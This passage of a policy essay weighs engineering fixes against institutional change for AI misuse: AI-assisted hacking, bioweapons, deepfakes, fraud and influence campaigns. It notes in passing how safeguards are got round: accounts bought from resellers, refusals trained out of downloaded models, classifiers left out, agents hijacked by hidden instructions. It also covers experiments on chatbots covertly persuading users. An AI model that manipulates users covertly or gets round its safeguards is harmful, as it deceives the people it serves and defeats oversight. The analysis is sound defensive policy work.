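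Real attacks are cruder. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with access to closed ones bought from illegal resellers. Both ways of getting a model are forms of displacement, and buying from resellers also gets around limits on individual accounts. The agency found that the attacks were noisy and easy to detect, that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them.

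A developer can also give a powerful model to defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The hope is that defenders will repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. Software companies can now find flaws faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the makers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

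A repair protects only the organisations that install it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders get a six-month head start. Organisations that remove half of their remaining weaknesses every two months will end with about 13 per cent of them, while those that remove a tenth every two months will end with about 73 per cent. AI may not help the slower organisations much. A hospital, for example, can't let an experimental agent reconfigure the systems its patients depend on, whereas an attacker doesn't care what breaks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar warning from an NCSC official that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers.

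For the strongest closed models, engineering fixes work if they are required (moderate confidence). Refusals, classifiers and customer checks can all keep a dangerous capability from most criminals, but a requirement is needed because the developer bears little of the harm if they fail. These measures delay misuse until open models catch up. Protecting the targets takes longer and depends on thousands of organisations. Software makers can make part of that work passive through automatic updates and safe default settings, which a law could require. The rest, such as finding forgotten passwords and watching for intruders, needs continuing effort, so behaviour or institutions must change (high confidence).

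### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires physical materials as well as knowledge, so defenders can intervene at more than one point. The harm could be so large that even a rare failure matters.

Data filtering looks more promising here than for hacking. Ziosi and colleagues found evidence that it can keep a model from learning a complex scientific subject, and most customers never ask about dangerous pathogens. In the 2025 experiment *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed such material from the training data, and the models resisted relearning it from as many as 300 million tokens of text. The models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can search for what it lacks. Filtering also makes the model less useful to vaccine developers, but an AI company could offer them a separate version after checking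 who they are.

Classifiers can cover the risks that filtering leaves, but they raise some false alarms. The 2025 classifiers that Anthropic invited people to attack increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. If one request in a million were dangerous, a classifier with that error rate would block about 3,800 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That many false alarms may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but a developer could not investigate every blocked user as a suspect.

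The last place to intervene is outside AI. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. These checks work whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

Screening fails if some suppliers don't do it. Suppose that 18 of 20 suppliers screen their orders and that each catches 95 per cent of dangerous ones. A buyer who tries one supplier at random has a 14.5 per cent chance of success, but one who keeps trying will eventually reach one of the two that don't screen. The change in household gas worked because a supplier converted everyone's gas, which left no poisonous gas in those homes.

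Screening costs a supplier money and drives away some customers, while nearly all the benefit goes to the public. A careful supplier therefore loses business to a careless one unless a rule binds both, and the rule has to cover suppliers abroad and companies that sell machines for making DNA. The engineering fix works if it is required, but confidence in this is moderate because, although the argument about suppliers that don't screen is strong, nobody has been able to measure how well these protections would stop a real attack.

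### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

*Deepfakes* are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos of real people. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but Hoffmann notes that incidents involving pornographic content surged only when "nudify" apps and video generators became widely available online. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Easy access seems to have mattered more than the invention itself, as it did when new methods of suicide spread.

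Most of these apps fall under what Hoffmann calls "harm by design", and the suggested remedy is to prohibit systems whose intended harm is unacceptable. App stores, payment companies and search engines can then refuse to do business with the apps, which would probably stop many impulsive users even if determined ones found another app. Developers of general-purpose image generators, by contrast, can train them to refuse to make sexual pictures of real people and add a classifier as a backup.

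Once a picture is public, the remedy is to remove it. Since May 2026, a 2025 American law has required online platforms to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. This is an active measure because the victim has to find the picture and report it. Platforms can make it more passive by using software to recognise further copies of a reported image. Criminal law may deter a classmate or a former partner, whom the police can usually identify, but it does little to deter an anonymous stranger abroad.

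Fraudsters use AI to imitate a relative's voice or a manager's face. They work for profit and will switch tools if one developer blocks them. The payment is a better place to intervene, because the money has to leave an account whichever tool they use. A bank can delay an unusual transfer or check that the name on the receiving account matches the intended recipient.

Banks have more reason to prevent fraud when they pay for failures. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the country, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost.

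Engineering fixes work against both deepfakes and fraud if they are required (moderate confidence). The duty to make them should fall on app stores, platforms and the makers of image generators for deepfakes, and mainly on banks for fraud.

### Influence campaigns and persuasion

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators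 also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

In both campaigns AI made the material cheaper to produce, but the operators still needed somebody to get it to an audience. Their successes came through a research centre and real publications, where an editor could have checked the author's identity. OpenAI's bans affect only people who use its models. A banned operator can write the same articles with an open model, which is nearly as good for plain text.

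AI can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

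This suggests that a foreign operator would struggle to shift opinion through occasional remarks. It does not show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion, because the open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention it. The people who control a popular chatbot are best placed to try covert persuasion on a large scale, and a shift of even 1 point could matter in a close election. A safeguard run by the company would not protect users from the company itself, so outside auditors would have to look for covert persuasion.

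Software rarely has a clear event to block. Persuading people is legal and often valuable, and a classifier that reads an article cannot tell whether its author exists or who paid for it. Platforms can detect networks of fake accounts, which helps, but operators will keep building new ones, so behaviour or institutions must change. We have moderate confidence that engineering fixes will not be enough, and low confidence about which institutions would help most. Editors who verify their contributors, disclosure of who pays for political messages and independent audits of chatbots all seem worth trying.

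### When anyone can download the model

Many of these protections work only because the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the weights are public, people can run copies that the developer's classifier does not screen.

| Protection | Developer runs the model | Anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Works, if the subject is separable | Still works, until somebody teaches the material back |
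| Training the model to refuse | Works against most requests | Users can train it away |
| Safeguard classifier | Works, but needs updating | Users can leave it out |
| Closing accounts and limiting use | Works until the attacker gets a new account | Does not apply |
| Screening DNA orders, checking payments | Works | Works |
| Securing the target | Works | Works |

An openly released model with a removable safeguard is like a locked gun in the home of an adult who has the key. The lock may stop a child or a careless visitor. Most people who download a model have no wish to harm anyone, but the safeguard does little to stop someone who has decided to cause harm.

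For hacking and biological weapons, a developer who plans to release the weights therefore has to rely on what it leaves out of the model. It should test this by having skilled people try to put the material back, because a score on the untouched model doesn't show whether they can. For deepfakes, the effort shifts towards removing pictures and prosecuting offenders. For influence campaigns, the classification hardly changes, since the developer's controls were never the main protection.

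Open release also has advantages. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and defenders with little money can use one to look for flaws in their own software. Withholding a model also achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. These are good reasons to judge each release by what it adds to the models people can already download. They are weaker for the first open model that can do something very dangerous, because the developer cannot undo the release if it turns out to be a mistake.

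The verdicts in the table assume that the developer still runs the model, except where the best fix lies outside it.

| Risk | Best fix | Event or hazard to act on? | Works without repeated effort? | Will people use up the gain, or attackers switch? | Will those responsible install it? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | Training against hidden instructions, with a classifier | Yes, the agent's action | Yes | Users may give agents more access; attackers may turn to other companies' customers | Yes for their own customers, less so for third parties | Engineering is enough for the owner's data and money (moderate); works if required to protect others |
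| Cyberattack | Safeguards on the strongest models; secure targets | Yes, the request and the break-in | Yes for safeguards and automatic updates; no for the rest of security | Attackers switch to open models and resold access | Not reliably; many targets are slow | Engineering works if required for the strongest models (moderate); behaviour or institutions must change for targets (high) |
| Biological weapons | Data filtering, classifiers and screening of DNA orders | Yes, the knowledge and the order | Mostly, though suppliers must check customers | Persistent buyers look for a supplier that doesn't screen | No, because careful suppliers lose business | Engineering works if it is required (moderate) |
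| Sexual deepfakes and fraud | Bans on harmful apps, automatic removal of copies, checks on payments | Yes, the picture and the payment | Partly; victims must still report pictures | Impulsive users may give up; professionals switch | Not makers of harmful apps; banks will if they bear the losses | Engineering works if it is required (moderate) |
| Influence campaigns and persuasion | Verified authors, disclosure of who pays, audits of chatbots | Rarely | No | Operators switch models and open new accounts | Not reliably | Behaviour or institutions must change (moderate that devices are not enough, low on which institutions would work) |
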